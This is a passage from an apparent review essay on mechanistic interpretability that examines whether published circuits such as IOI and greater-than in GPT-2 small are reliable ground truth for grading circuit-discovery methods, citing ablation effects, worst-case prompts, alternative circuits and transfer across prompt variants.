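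Seth and colleagues give the most practical explanation. They describe IOI as a behaviour with a known mechanism, which makes it suitable for checking discovery methods. They also say a shortage of matched prompts is the practical bottleneck that has kept circuit discovery largely confined to the usual tasks.

In *S3martCirc*, released in September 2026 with a 2027 copyright date, Zheng, He and colleagues (2027) present a method that selects components and sorts them into two broad roles at the same time. They chose GPT-2 because researchers have examined it so thoroughly, and added Llama 3.2 1B and Qwen 3 1.7B to see whether the method works on other models. They test it on IOI and on completing three-letter acronyms, both of which have published circuits in GPT-2. They treat the IOI circuit as ground truth and report that their method recovers more of it than most alternatives. They write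 that this "increases the credibility of its discovered circuits", particularly where no ground truth is available. The streetlight worry is about this step from IOI to unknown behaviours, although their experiments on the other two models provide some separate support.

| Method | Tasks in language models | Models | Main measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC (2023) | IOI, greater-than, docstring, induction | GPT-2 small and smaller models | Overlap with published circuits; KL divergence for induction |
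| EAP (2023) | IOI, greater-than, docstring | GPT-2 small and a smaller model | Overlap |
| EAP-IG (2024) | IOI, greater-than and four others | GPT-2 small | Faithfulness |
| Edge pruning (2024) | IOI, greater-than, pronouns, Boolean expressions | GPT-2 small, CodeLlama-13B | Faithfulness and task performance |
| IBCircuit (2025) | IOI, greater-than | GPT-2 small, GPT-2 XL | Overlap and faithfulness |
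| Certified Circuits (2026) | IOI, a harder IOI, greater-than | GPT-2 small | Accuracy and circuit size |
| S3martCirc (2026) | IOI, acronyms | GPT-2, Llama 3.2 1B, Qwen 3 1.7B | Damage when the circuit is removed; overlap |

IOI appears in every row and greater-than in all but one, but induction appears only in the ACDC row. Induction is also missing from the 16 tasks that come with CircuitKIT. It may matter more to the field as an explanation than as a test for new algorithms. These papers are examples, not a survey, so they can't show what share of the literature depends on the same tasks, but they do suggest that researchers change the model more readily than the task. For example, Seth and colleagues tried EAP-IG on six model families but still used IOI and greater-than for that comparison.

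### The case for sharing a few circuits

Testing a new method against the IOI circuit saves researchers from repeating the long series of patching experiments that Wang and colleagues needed to find it. The tests also take little compute. In Seth and colleagues' comparison, five of the six methods finished IOI in under two and a half minutes, including two faithfulness tests, and ACDC took 55 minutes. Researchers can therefore try many variants of a method, which would take too much compute on a very large model.

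Moving to a new behaviour takes data preparation as well as computing time. When Seth and colleagues prepared a dataset of requests that a model should refuse, they had to discard 69 of their 334 matched pairs because the two prompts in each pair didn't line up token by token.

A common task also makes methods easier to compare. If every team chose its own task, nobody could tell whether a better score came from a better method or an easier task. But teams have to share the test procedure as well as the sentences for their scores to be comparable. ACDC had the largest area under the curve on IOI when Conmy and colleagues tested it, but found only 13 percent of the published heads when Seth and colleagues did. Seth and colleagues attribute the poor result to their protocol, which forces ACDC's variable set of edges into a fixed number of components.

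The best argument for testing on a known circuit may be that researchers can find faults that don't show up in a score. Wang and colleagues had documented the negative name movers, which lower the logit of the correct name. Conmy and colleagues could therefore tell that ACDC missed these heads when it used the logit difference, and that it found them with the KL divergence only at very low thresholds. On an unfamiliar behaviour, a circuit without such heads would have seemed to perform well. Conmy and colleagues concluded that any method which optimises a single measure will tend to miss components that harm performance. They reached this conclusion, which applies to behaviours far from IOI, by comparing ACDC's output with a detailed account of one circuit.

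Studying one case closely has also led to discoveries about language models in general. Wang and colleagues found that backup heads take over when the name movers are disabled. In 2024, Rushing and Nanda reported the same kind of compensation, now called self-repair, in several model families when they ablated single heads on ordinary text. Anyone who judges a component by removing it therefore has to allow for self-repair, even outside IOI. But the compensation they found was partial and varied widely from prompt to prompt, unlike the nearly complete recovery in IOI.

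Parts of the IOI circuit also turn up in other tasks. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick reported in 2024 that the circuit also exists in a larger GPT-2 model, and that most of its heads help with a different-looking task about the colours of objects. Both tasks require the model to pick one of several candidates in the prompt and copy it, so the overlap is good evidence that circuits for copying tasks share parts. Zheng and colleagues similarly observe that the published circuit for acronyms has previous-token heads, and heads that move letters to the output much as the name movers move names.

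Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov tested the limits of reuse by running the circuit for one task on the prompts of another. The greater-than circuit also worked for price ranges and rising sequences of numbers, and the circuits for capitals and countries worked on each other's prompts. Most other pairs had almost no faithfulness across tasks, although every pair shared some components. Two tasks can therefore use some of the same heads and MLPs without having mechanisms similar enough for a researcher to predict one from the other.

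In 2024, Tigges and colleagues tested whether circuits stay the same across training and model size. They tracked the circuits for several simple tasks, including IOI and greater-than, during the training of models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. Individual heads gained and lost their roles, but the overall algorithm mostly stayed the same, and models of different sizes used similar algorithms. This is a good reason to expect an account of IOI in GPT-2 small to be informative about IOI in a somewhat larger model. It is much weaker evidence about other behaviours, because the study covered only short, well-defined tasks that small models can do.

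## Are the published circuits accurate enough to grade against?

A method that recovers the published IOI heads reproduces the findings of Wang and colleagues, so it captures the model's mechanism only as well as their circuit does. They wrote that this circuit "fails to pass the most challenging tests". Later researchers have measured how far it falls short, and some have asked whether there is a single correct circuit.

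### Gaps in the answer keys

The IOI circuit fell short on completeness, which requires it to keep behaving like the model when both lose the same heads. The circuit's and model's logit differences stayed close when Wang and colleagues removed random heads or a whole class of heads, such as the name movers. But when they searched for the most damaging combinations, adding one head at a time to the set being removed, they found sets that made the logit differences diverge by as much as 3.09, or 87 percent of the model's original logit difference. These sets mixed heads from several classes and usually had no obvious interpretation. The smaller 13-head circuit did about as badly in this search, so the full circuit's 13 additional heads did little to improve completeness on this test.

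To turn the circuit into an answer key, Conmy and colleagues had to specify its edges, so they linked every head in each class to every head in the classes it feeds. On 50 sentences from a single template, this version had a logit difference of 3.24, or 79 percent of the full model's 4.11. Their version of the greater-than circuit did somewhat better, with a probability difference of 0.72 against the full model's 0.84. The published greater-than circuit includes every connection into the heads' queries, but these would have made up more than half of the answer key, so they kept only the ones from the early MLPs. An algorithm's score on greater-than therefore depends partly on that decision.

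On the docstring task, the published circuit used as the answer key performed worse than one of the circuits graded against it. The published circuit has 37 edges and gave an average logit difference of −1.6, meaning that it favoured a wrong argument name on average, while the full model scored 0.48. A larger version that includes all the connections among the eight published heads has 464 edges and scored −0.62. ACDC found a circuit of 258 edges that scored 0.58, and its predictions over the whole vocabulary were also closer to the full model's. Grading ACDC's circuit against the 37-edge one would count more than 200 of its edges as mistakes.

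One of the IOI researchers later tested the circuit with causal scrubbing, which is stricter than the original test. Causal scrubbing treats a circuit as a full hypothesis about which paths carry which information, and replaces the activations on every other path with activations from other prompts. When information could pass through any MLP on its way between the circuit's heads, 50 percent of the original logit difference remained. When only the direct connections between those heads were kept, 22 percent remained. The drop suggests that the MLPs play a role between the heads that the published account leaves out. The results also varied a great deal from sentence to sentence, with standard deviations of 57 and 64 percentage points.

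### How the ablation changes the score

These percentages depend on the test as well as the circuit. Miller and colleagues kept the IOI circuit fixed and varied the test. The circuit is a claim about connections, but Wang and colleagues tested it by ablating whole heads. Ablating a head changes what it sends to every later component, whereas ablating an edge affects only one of them. When Miller and colleagues ablated edges instead, the scores rose. The test that best matches the original hypothesis ablates edges at the specified token positions, and its median score was well over 100 percent.

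Patching in activations from single three-name sentences gave lower faithfulness than patching in averages, though the difference wasn't statistically significant for edges. Ablating at every token position, rather than leaving the circuit's heads alone at their own positions, also lowered faithfulness. Scores were higher when the averages were taken over more sentences, and they also varied with the order of the names.

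A circuit's faithfulness score also depends on whether the averaging comes before or after the percentage is taken. Wang and colleagues averaged the logit differences first. Suppose the model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 1, and the circuit's are 3 and 2. Both averages are 2.5, so the circuit scores 100 percent, but only because its two errors cancel out. Taking the percentage for each prompt first gives 75 and 200, which average to 137.5. Something similar happens in the real data. Miller and colleagues found that scores for the middle half of the prompts could span as much as 50 percentage points, and they concluded that the circuit is faithful on average but not for many individual prompts.

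There may be no single correct ablation, because the choice of ablation partly defines the task. Setting the components outside the circuit to zero removes whatever makes the model predict that a name comes next, so a circuit has to include that mechanism to pass. Replacing their outputs with averages over three-name sentences keeps that information, so the circuit only has to pick between names.

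Miller and colleagues demonstrated the problem on one of the compiled Tracr models, whose program is known. One edge carries only the positions of the tokens. These are the same in every prompt, so patching from another prompt leaves them intact and the edge looks unnecessary, whereas zeroing the edge destroys them. Conmy and colleagues used an answer key that included the edge, although their algorithms searched by patching. Once Miller and colleagues matched the key to the ablation and made two of the three algorithms work on edges, all three recovered the circuit perfectly, which suggests that the earlier low scores had come largely from the grading.

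### Overlap and faithfulness

Two circuits can share most of their components and still behave differently. In their 2024 paper on EAP-IG, Hanna and colleagues found that EAP and EAP-IG both overlapped heavily with circuits found by real patching, but EAP's circuits were less faithful on several tasks. Overlap gives every component the same weight, so a circuit that lacks the connection from the input to the first MLP can still have high overlap, even though it may not work at all.

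One study tested how closely circuit overlap tracks faithfulness across tasks by running circuits for different tasks on each other's prompts. It measured overlap as intersection over union, the number of components two circuits share divided by the number that appear in either. The circuits for naming a capital's country and for naming a category had an overlap of 0.58. The category circuit reached a faithfulness of 0.61 on capitals, but the capitals circuit reached only 0.2 on categories. Overlap is the same in both directions, so it can't predict both results. The category circuit was much larger, which probably helped it on other tasks.

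Across all the pairs, overlap and faithfulness were still strongly correlated, at 0.86 for nodes and 0.83 for edges. But much of the correlation comes from the extremes. Unsurprisingly, circuits with almost nothing in common don't work on each other's tasks, and nearly identical ones do. Hanna and colleagues concluded that moderate overlap predicts little. They suggested weighting each edge by its importance, which would require researchers to publish importance scores with their circuits.

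Comparing a method's output with a published circuit can still reveal parts the method missed, as when ACDC left out the negative name movers, but only if the published circuit includes those parts.

### The worst prompts

A circuit can also match the model well on average but fail badly on some prompts. To look for such prompts, *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* (uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) ran the published circuit for each of three tasks on all million combinations of 1,000 prompts and 1,000 counterfactual prompts, and measured the KL divergence between the circuit's predictions and the model's.

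| Circuit | Mean | 99th percentile | Worst case | Mean with the original pairing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 5.15 | 9.25 | 14.64 | 0.59 |
| Docstring | 3.91 | 8.03 | 12.07 | 1.38 |
| Greater-than | 2.09 | 4.23 | 5.31 | 0.08 |

The worst IOI prompt was "Then, Tiffany and Sean went to the house. Sean gave a basketball to". The model's top answer was "Tiffany", while the circuit's was "them". Nothing about the prompt is unusual. The researchers noticed that romantic objects were common among the failures and suspect that some components outside the circuit activate only in such contexts. The ten worst cases are better evidence that the object matters than that romance does. Six involve a kiss or a necklace, but four of those six are the same sentence about Erica and Justin, and the other four cases involve a basketball.

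The test is harsh because the mean, 99th percentile and worst case come from freely mixed prompts, so the counterfactual may differ in place and object as well as names. In the worst case, the counterfactual was "Then, Samuel and Adam went to the garden. Daniel gave a drink to", for which "them" is a natural ending. The KL divergence therefore penalises the circuit for not explaining how the model decides that a name comes next, which it was never meant to explain. With the original pairing, where only the names change, the average divergence is far lower. Even then, the worst IOI case lay more than 15 standard deviations from the mean. In such cases the circuit failed at choosing between names, the behaviour it is meant to explain, and confidently predicted the repeated name or a name from the counterfactual prompt.

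The Greater-than circuit was much more accurate. Even in its ten worst cases, it had the same top answer as the model. Its failures also followed a predictable pattern, since most combined a late start year such as 94, which leaves few valid answers, with a counterfactual year of 01, which allows nearly all of them.

### More than one circuit for the same task

All of this assumes there is one right circuit, even if nobody has described it perfectly. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) challenge that assumption in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*. They used a method that, like edge pruning, learns which edges to keep. After finding one circuit, they ran the search again with a penalty for reusing its edges. For IOI in GPT-2 small, this gave one circuit with 1,158 edges and another with 1,289. Both chose the right name every time, yet they shared only 96 edges, an overlap of 4.1 percent. Two random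 sets of those sizes would share about 46.

The shared core shrank as they added more circuits. Twenty runs without the penalty shared 20 edges, and twenty runs with it shared 11. They found similar pairs of circuits for the docstring task and several grammar tests. Other methods were also unstable. ACDC returned different IOI circuits when Chen and colleagues changed the order in which it processed the heads in a layer, and EAP did so when they changed the names in the prompts.

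They also offer a theoretical reason to expect this. If each edge makes a roughly separate contribution to the output, a circuit's output is the sum of those contributions. The number of possible sums grows enormously with the size of the model, so many different sets of edges will add up to nearly the same total. As long as the right answer leads by a comfortable margin, the small differences between those totals don't change which name scores highest.

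How much this undermines the published circuit depends on what counts as doing the task. In the main experiments, a circuit succeeded if it ranked the right name above the wrong one with everything else set to zero. That requirement is loose enough that the smallest circuit found, which has three edges, gets 86.7 percent of IOI prompts right. Its edges run from the input to the first MLP, from there to the values of head 10.7, and from that head to the output.

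Head 10.7 is one of the negative name movers, which lower the score of any name they attend to. With nothing feeding its queries and keys, the head should spread its attention evenly over the sentence. "John" appears twice and "Mary" once, so the head would lower the score of "John" more, leaving "Mary" with the higher score. If the three edges work this way, they solve the task by a method that the full model hardly depends on. Removing any one of the three edges from the full model left its accuracy at 99.8 percent or higher, although removing any two lowered it to about 31 percent.

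A stricter target gives more consistent circuits. When Chen and colleagues ran edge pruning with its usual objective, matching the model's predictions over the whole vocabulary, the least similar pair of IOI circuits overlapped by 34 percent. When the objective was only to pick the right name, the overlap was 6 percent. They consider the higher figure a side effect of preserving output unrelated to the task. But a circuit is supposed to explain what this model does, and many subgraphs could pick the right name without resembling the model's own computation. The experiments make a good case that accuracy can't single out a circuit, but they don't show that the model has twenty separate ways of doing IOI. Still, an overlap of 34 percent is low, and a method could miss much of the published circuit without being wrong.

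### The model's own mistakes

Examining a model's errors is one way to tell its computation from a mere solution to the task. Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, had the model and each circuit choose between the two names in an IOI sentence. GPT-2 small chose the wrong name in 884 of 100,000 test sentences. They counted how often each circuit made the same choice as the model, separately for the sentences the model got right and wrong.

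When they replaced everything outside the circuits with averages, the circuits matched 97.3 to 99.5 percent of the model's correct choices but only 11.4 to 41.7 percent of its errors:

| IOI circuit | Size | Faithfulness, using averages | Errors reproduced, using averages | Errors reproduced, using patching | Errors reproduced, using learned constants |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published circuit | 26 heads | 0.96 | 15.2% | 40.6% | 10.0% |
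| ACDC | 402 edges | 1.17 | 11.8% | 24.8% | 8.1% |
| EAP-IG | 6,498 edges | 0.99 | 41.7% | 51.4% | 44.0% |
| Edge pruning | 256–268 edges | 1.49 | 11.4% | 17.6% | 15.2% |

Choosing between the two names at random would reproduce half of the model's errors. Most of these circuits reproduce far fewer because they give the right answer where the model doesn't. The EAP-IG circuit comes closest, but it contains a fifth of the model's edges. Patching raised the share of errors that the published circuit reproduces to 40.6 percent, but the circuit's agreement with the model on correct answers fell to 91.2 percent, so some of the gain may only reflect a less reliable circuit. These failures barely affect the usual scores because the model errs on less than 1 percent of the sentences. A circuit could miss every error and still agree with the model 99 percent of the time.

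The rarity of errors only partly explains why circuits reproduce them less often than correct answers. Zhang and colleagues ran EAP-IG on multiple-choice science questions from MIB, where Gemma-2 2B gets 38 percent of the discovery examples wrong. A circuit with 1 percent of the edges reproduced 80.3 percent of the model's correct choices and 54.4 percent of its errors. On IOI, they gave errors half of the total weight in ACDC's circuit search. This raised the share of errors reproduced from 9.3 to 37.0 percent but lowered agreement on correct answers from 98.7 to 91.0 percent.

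Another possible explanation is that the model's errors are close calls that any small disturbance would flip. To test this, the paper compared errors with correct answers that the model had chosen by an equally narrow margin. On the science questions, this removed much of the gap, and in some settings all of it. It made little difference on IOI, where the published circuit still matched 94.9 percent of the close correct answers and 14.8 percent of the errors. The docstring results were mixed, and one EAP-IG circuit there reproduced errors slightly better than correct answers.

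Zhang and colleagues then tried to repair the published IOI circuit. Each of its heads is active only at certain positions in the sentence, so they searched 3,574 other combinations of head and position, including new positions for heads already in the circuit, and added 63. On 26,000 new sentences, the repaired circuit reproduced 75.1 percent of the model's 225 errors, up from 14.2 percent, while agreement on correct answers fell from 99.3 to 98.9 percent. Random additions with the same structure reproduced between 17 and 41 percent of the errors. Biasing the circuit towards the repeated name, with the same loss on correct answers, reproduced 20 percent. The 63 additions therefore carry information about which sentences the model gets wrong. In a further check on 5,200 sentences, the loss on correct answers was larger, at 0.85 percentage points.

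Zhang and colleagues traced how the repaired circuit reproduced 137 more of the model's errors than the original circuit did. For example, the model wrongly completes "Then, Sara and Courtney went to the hospital. Courtney gave a bone to" with "Courtney". In the repaired circuit, information about the object changes what the S-inhibition heads pass on, and the name movers then attend more to the wrong name. Feeding only this altered signal into the original circuit reproduced 120 of the 137 errors. Replacing the information from the object's position with that of "snack" corrected 107 of the 137.

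In the published account, the object plays no role in choosing the name. The result therefore supports what uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso suspected from the worst prompts, although it doesn't show why a bone misleads the model. A second route starts with five heads in the first layer, which change the representation of the correct name so that the name movers retrieve it less. Changing only that route reproduced 35 of the errors.

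Wang and colleagues set out to explain how GPT-2 small does the task, not why it sometimes fails, and their circuit can be a good account of the successes. But the same name movers and S-inhibition heads produce the errors once they receive the missing inputs, so the failures come from the same mechanism. The omissions also affect grading, because an algorithm would score lower for finding heads 0.3, 0.5 and 0.6. These are among the five first-layer heads that matter for the second route, but the published circuit includes none of them.

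Zhang and colleagues call the test necessary but not sufficient, since a circuit could reproduce the model's errors for the wrong reasons. They repaired only one circuit, so nobody knows whether others have similar gaps. They also had to leave out the greater-than circuit, which looks the most accurate of the reference circuits on other tests. GPT-2 small's top choice on that task is always valid, so there are no errors to reproduce.

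### Can a partial answer key still rank methods?

Even if the published IOI circuit is incomplete, it can still rank methods correctly, provided that its omissions are unrelated to the differences between the methods. Suppose a model uses 30 heads for a task and the published circuit lists 20 of them. Method A finds 24 of the 30 and method B finds 18. If each method finds listed and unlisted heads at the same rate, A finds 16 of the listed heads and B finds 12, so the ranking is right. But if B looks for the same kind of head as the original researchers did, it might find 17 of the listed heads and one unlisted head, while A finds 14 of the listed heads and all ten unlisted ones. B would then score higher, and A's ten unlisted heads would count against it.

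The second case is plausible for IOI. Wang and colleagues found the circuit's attention heads by patching, starting with those that affect the output most directly. Most automated methods also use patching or approximate it, so these methods are likely to find the same large effects and miss the same small ones.

Agreement with the published circuits is still informative. In one run on IOI, ACDC selected nine heads, and all nine were in the published circuit. The odds of this happening by chance are about one in 18 million, so the method is clearly picking up something real. Disagreement is harder to interpret, because a head outside the published circuit may be a mistake or a discovery, and a missing head may mean that the method found another circuit that works just as well.

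The answer key and the methods graded against it also need to use the same ablation. Conmy and colleagues graded ACDC, subnetwork probing (which learns what to switch off) and HISP (which scores components from gradients) against the same IOI edges. When the algorithms used patching, ACDC came first with an area under the curve of 0.87, and HISP came last with 0.79. With zero ablation, HISP came first with 0.79 and ACDC fell to 0.54. We can't tell from either ranking which algorithm is better without a reason to prefer one ablation.

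Large differences in overlap are more reliable than small ones, which may be due to a single head. But even large differences can be misleading, since CD-T had the lowest overlap in the CircuitKIT comparison and was still among the most faithful methods.

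## Do the circuits hold when the prompts change?

Most tests so far have used sentences very similar to the ones researchers used to find the circuits. In Wang and colleagues' IOI sentences, the wrong name always occurs twice and the right name once. A circuit that works on these sentences might explain how GPT-2 small identifies indirect objects in general, or only how it handles that pattern.

### Repeating the right name

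Wang and colleagues themselves tried to make the model fail. They reasoned that if it avoids a repeated name, repeating the right name as well should confuse it. They inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" between the trip to the store and John's gift. GPT-2 small then preferred "John" to "Mary" 23.4 percent of the time, up from 0.7 percent, and the average logit difference fell from 3.55 to 1.23. When the inserted sentence mentioned John instead, so that the wrong name occurred three times, the error rate was only 0.4 percent, so the extra sentence alone didn't cause the errors.

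The account of the circuit correctly predicted that these prompts would be harder, but it doesn't explain why the model still gets more than three quarters of them right. Both names are repeated, so the rule of discarding repeated names leaves nothing to output. Wang and colleagues wrote that they didn't fully understand these cases, but they noticed that the S-inhibition heads, which normally attend to the second "John", also attended to the second "Mary".

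*Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues, 2024) compares the published circuit with the full model on prompts of this kind. One set adds "Mary was happy" to the usual sentence, and another also adds "Mary sat on a bench". On the second set, a rule that discards the most repeated name would output "John".

| Prompts | Model's logit difference | Circuit's logit difference | Circuit as a share of model |
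|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary IOI | 3.48 | 3.12 | 0.90 |
| "Mary" twice | 2.12 | 2.72 | 1.29 |
| "Mary" three times | 1.23 | 3.17 | 2.59 |

The circuit does well on prompts that its own rule can't solve, and much better than the model it is supposed to explain. Nainani and colleagues traced this to how researchers test circuits. The published circuit specifies token positions, and information about repetition can enter it only at the second "John". The test replaces everything outside the circuit with averages, which removes the information that "Mary" is also repeated. The S-inhibition heads therefore receive information about only one repeated name, "John", which is the wrong answer, so the circuit can hardly fail.

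In the full model, S-inhibition head 8.6 divides its attention about equally between the second "John" and the second "Mary". In the isolated circuit, it attends to "John" more than twice as much. Two other S-inhibition heads favour "John" even in the full model, which may be why the model still usually gets the answer right.

Nainani and colleagues then repeated Wang and colleagues' search on the new prompts and found no new heads. They kept all 26 heads and added 10 edges to the original 110, so that information about the second "Mary" could reach the duplicate-token and previous-token heads. For prompts with a third "Mary", they added another 10 edges. The enlarged circuits produced just under 80 percent of the model's logit difference.

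They conclude that the circuit generalises surprisingly well. That is fair for the heads, but the reported 92 percent edge overlap isn't independent evidence, because they started from the published circuit and only added to it. The rule doesn't generalise, and they have no complete replacement for it. They do have a clue about how the model chooses between two repeated names. The model does better when the right name comes first, and one of the previous-token heads mostly tracks whichever name came first.

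### Swapping circuits between versions of a task

Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, tested many more prompt changes on GPT-2 small, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They wrote 32 variants of four tasks: IOI, addition, entity binding (reading which object is in which box, then naming the contents of one box) and sequence completion, a form of induction. They compared variants that differ in one respect, such as the number of people, the word order or the kind of name.

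For each variant they ran EAP-IG on 600 prompts and kept the top 5 percent of edges. They then tested each circuit on the other variant in the pair:

shortfall(i → j) = f(C_j, D_j) − f(C_i, D_j)

Here f is faithfulness, C_i is the circuit from variant i, and D_j is a set of 200 test prompts from variant j. The shortfall is how much worse C_i does on D_j than variant j's own circuit, C_j. Rai and colleagues counted a transfer as a failure only if the shortfall exceeded a noise floor, which they estimated by resampling the test prompts.

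One IOI variant replaces the names with "Person X" and "Person Y". On these prompts in GPT-2 small, the circuit found on the variant scored 0.83 and the circuit found on ordinary names scored 0.56, a gap of 27 percentage points against a noise floor of 4. On prompts with ordinary names, the variant's circuit scored 13 points below the ordinary-name circuit, so neither circuit transferred.

| Task | Pairs | Both ways | One way | Neither way |
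|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI, GPT-2 small | 7 | 0 | 6 | 1 |
| IOI, two larger models | 14 | 3 | 8 | 3 |
| Entity binding, two larger models | 101 | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition, Llama | 5 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Sequence completion, all three models | 9 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 136 | 43 | 86 | 7 |

Three quarters of the pairs are for entity binding, so the totals mostly reflect it. The rows on IOI and sequence completion are more relevant to the reference circuits.

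A one-way transfer is hard to interpret. One mechanism may include the other, the two may partly overlap, or one set of prompts may simply yield a better circuit. In GPT-2 small, the circuit from sentences with the right name first ("Mary and John") scored only 0.52 on sentences with the wrong name first ("John and Mary"), where that variant's own circuit scored 0.85. The wrong-name-first circuit did almost as well on right-name-first sentences as their own circuit, 0.55 against 0.59. On every other IOI variant, it came within about 0.06 of that variant's own circuit or beat it. One circuit may therefore cover most of these variants, even though no pair transferred both ways.

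Rai and colleagues therefore treat only the seven failures in both directions as strong evidence of different mechanisms. The circuits' edges support this reading, with a median overlap of 0.45 for those seven pairs and 0.55 for pairs that failed in only one direction. Circuits from two halves of the same variant overlapped by only 0.58, so the pairs that failed in one direction were nearly as similar as the method's consistency allows.

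The discovery method also affects the result. Rai and colleagues repeated some of the IOI comparisons in GPT-2 small using real patching instead of EAP-IG's estimates. The circuits for names and for "Person X" again failed on each other's prompts, but the circuits for ordinary sentences and for sentences that repeat the right name now worked equally well on each other's. The count of zero out of seven is therefore specific to EAP-IG. The failure with "Person X" looks robust, since it also occurred in all three models.

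Sequence completion gave much cleaner results. In the easiest version, the prompt lists five names twice and then the first four again, and the model supplies the fifth. In the harder versions, the last name might have come before different names earlier in the prompt, such as "Sam" before both "Tom" and "Rachel", so the model also has to match the one or two names before it. GPT-2 small got only 65 percent of the hardest prompts right, yet circuits found on one version and tested on another scored no more than about 0.01 below that version's own circuit.

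These nine successes come from the same three comparisons in three models, and each comparison changes how much of the sequence has to match. Rai and colleagues didn't try different wording or different kinds of token, and IOI broke most clearly when the kind of name changed. For changes in complexity in GPT-2 small, sequence completion transferred both ways in all three pairs and IOI in none of three. So the easy cases do differ from each other, but on a narrower range of changes than the totals suggest.

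### The same heads with different inputs

Nainani and colleagues found that the model used the same heads on new prompts, while many of Rai and colleagues' IOI circuits transferred badly. These results are compatible if the heads stay the same but the information passing between them changes. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence of this by tracing a separate circuit for every IOI prompt that the model got right. The method follows the causes of each attention pattern back through a single run of the model, without counterfactual prompts.

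In GPT-2 small, the circuits fell into two clean groups according to which name came first, and the wording of the template made little difference. Name mover head 9.9 appeared in both groups but received very different signals. Several earlier heads marked the right name as the second item in a pair when it came second, but the signals were less specific when it came first. Franco and colleagues used a language model to write these descriptions and call them suggestive. The grouping fits Wang and colleagues' finding that GPT-2 small mostly avoids a position in the sentence rather than a particular name.

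Pythia-160M, a model of similar size, showed the opposite sensitivity, with its circuits grouping by the wording of the template. A researcher therefore can't predict from GPT-2 small which prompt changes will matter in another model.

### One circuit for two tasks

If different prompts rely on different mechanisms, we might hope that a discovery method would fail visibly when it has to fit them all into one circuit. Rai and colleagues tested this by mixing two tasks on purpose. They replaced half of the IOI prompts with sequence completion, ran EAP-IG on the mixture, and tested the resulting circuit on each task separately. All the circuits had the same number of edges. The faithfulness scores for GPT-2 small were:

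| Prompts used to find the circuit | Score on IOI | Score on sequence completion |
|---|---|---|
| IOI | 0.63 | 0.24 |
| Sequence completion | −0.47 | 0.60 |
| Half of each | 0.63 | 0.63 |

The circuits for the separate tasks are nearly useless on each other's prompts, but the mixed circuit is as faithful as either of them is on its own task. About 27 percent of the mixed circuit's edges are in both separate circuits, 39 percent are only in the IOI circuit, 32 percent are only in the other, and 2 percent are in neither. EAP-IG has mostly combined parts of two circuits, which cannot be seen from the faithfulness score.

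IOI and sequence completion are somewhat related, since both use induction heads. Addition and entity binding have less in common, but the result for them in Llama was similar. The addition circuit scored 0.92 on addition and −0.17 on entity binding, while the mixed circuit scored 0.92 and 0.70.

The size of the circuits probably contributes to the effect by leaving room for two mechanisms. Five percent of GPT-2 small's edges is about 1,600, and edge pruning has found IOI circuits with fewer than 300. The effect also isn't universal. When Rai and colleagues used plain EAP on addition and entity binding in Llama, the mixed circuit scored 0.71 on addition but only 0.08 on entity binding. They say only that the problem can occur without showing up in the score.

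As a remedy, they propose sorting the prompts before looking for circuits. They calculate which edges matter for each prompt, group prompts with similar patterns, and run the usual method on each group. On a mixture of IOI and sequence completion in GPT-2 small, this produced seven groups, none containing both tasks. It also separated the variants in the seven pairs that had failed both ways, but for the other pairs, the resulting circuits were not consistently more distinct than circuits from random groups. The grouping can detect large differences in mechanism, but it doesn't resolve the ambiguous one-way cases.

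### Adding distractions

Anani and colleagues tested their certified circuits, which leave out edges that EAP-IG selects inconsistently, on prompts with distracting details. They had found the circuits on ordinary prompts. In one IOI example with distracting details, Nicholas looks around the school while Jennifer talks about a snack, and then he hands over the snack. They measured how often the circuit's top prediction was the right answer, tried many circuit sizes and reported the best result.

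On ordinary IOI prompts, the plain EAP-IG circuit reached its best accuracy with 30 percent of the model's edges. With distractions it needed 80 percent, and the certified circuit needed 49 percent. There were only 100 test prompts, the plain circuit's best score was 99 percent, and Anani and colleagues describe the accuracy curves as flat over most sizes. A single prompt could therefore move the peak a long way, so the plain circuit's increase isn't strong evidence that the smaller circuit had fitted the template.

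The harder version of IOI adds a clause in which the two people keep discussing the object. The plain circuit got 85 percent of these prompts right, the certified circuit 91 percent, and the full model only 79 percent. The two circuits differ by six prompts, and Anani and colleagues reported the best of nine certification settings for each test. Both circuits succeed on prompts where the full model fails, so as explanations of the model they have the same fault as the published circuit on the prompts that repeat "Mary".

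Their greater-than circuits needed no more edges with distractions than without. But their version of the task accepts only the year immediately after the start year, while the original has many valid answers, so the result doesn't show whether the original circuit would be as robust to distractions.

### Scoring a method on one template

The choice of template can determine which method scores higher. Suppose one method returned the circuit that Rai and colleagues found using sentences with the right name first, and another returned the circuit they found using sentences with the wrong name first. The first method would score higher on a benchmark with the right name first (0.59 versus 0.55) but lower on one with the wrong name first (0.52 versus 0.85). Edge pruning's advantage on IOI also depended on the number of templates.

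Pooling the templates doesn't solve the problem. When Rai and colleagues ran EAP-IG on both name orders together, the circuit scored 0.73 on the mixed test prompts. It scored 0.76 on those with the wrong name first but only 0.40 on those with the right name first, so the overall score hid a large failure. Even a circuit that scores well on every template may combine several mechanisms, as the mixing experiment showed.

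A score on one IOI template therefore measures how well a method finds a circuit for that template. To support a claim about IOI, researchers would need to test the circuit on other name orders, kinds of name and sentence structures, and report each score separately. They should also compare the circuit with the full model on each variant, because a circuit that outperforms the model on a variant no longer explains the model's behaviour. For sequence completion, the length of the match seems to make little difference, but researchers should check before assuming the same of a new behaviour. Even if a circuit passes all these checks, the method that found it may not work on a different task.

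## Do methods that do well on GPT-2 do well on other models and tasks?

If researchers have fitted their methods to IOI in GPT-2 small, the methods that rank highest there should no longer rank highest on other models and tasks. Researchers can check this by comparing the methods on the same task in another model, or on another task in the same model. A comparison that changes both, such as IOI in GPT-2 small against science questions in Llama, can't show which change affected the rankings.

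### How MIB compares methods

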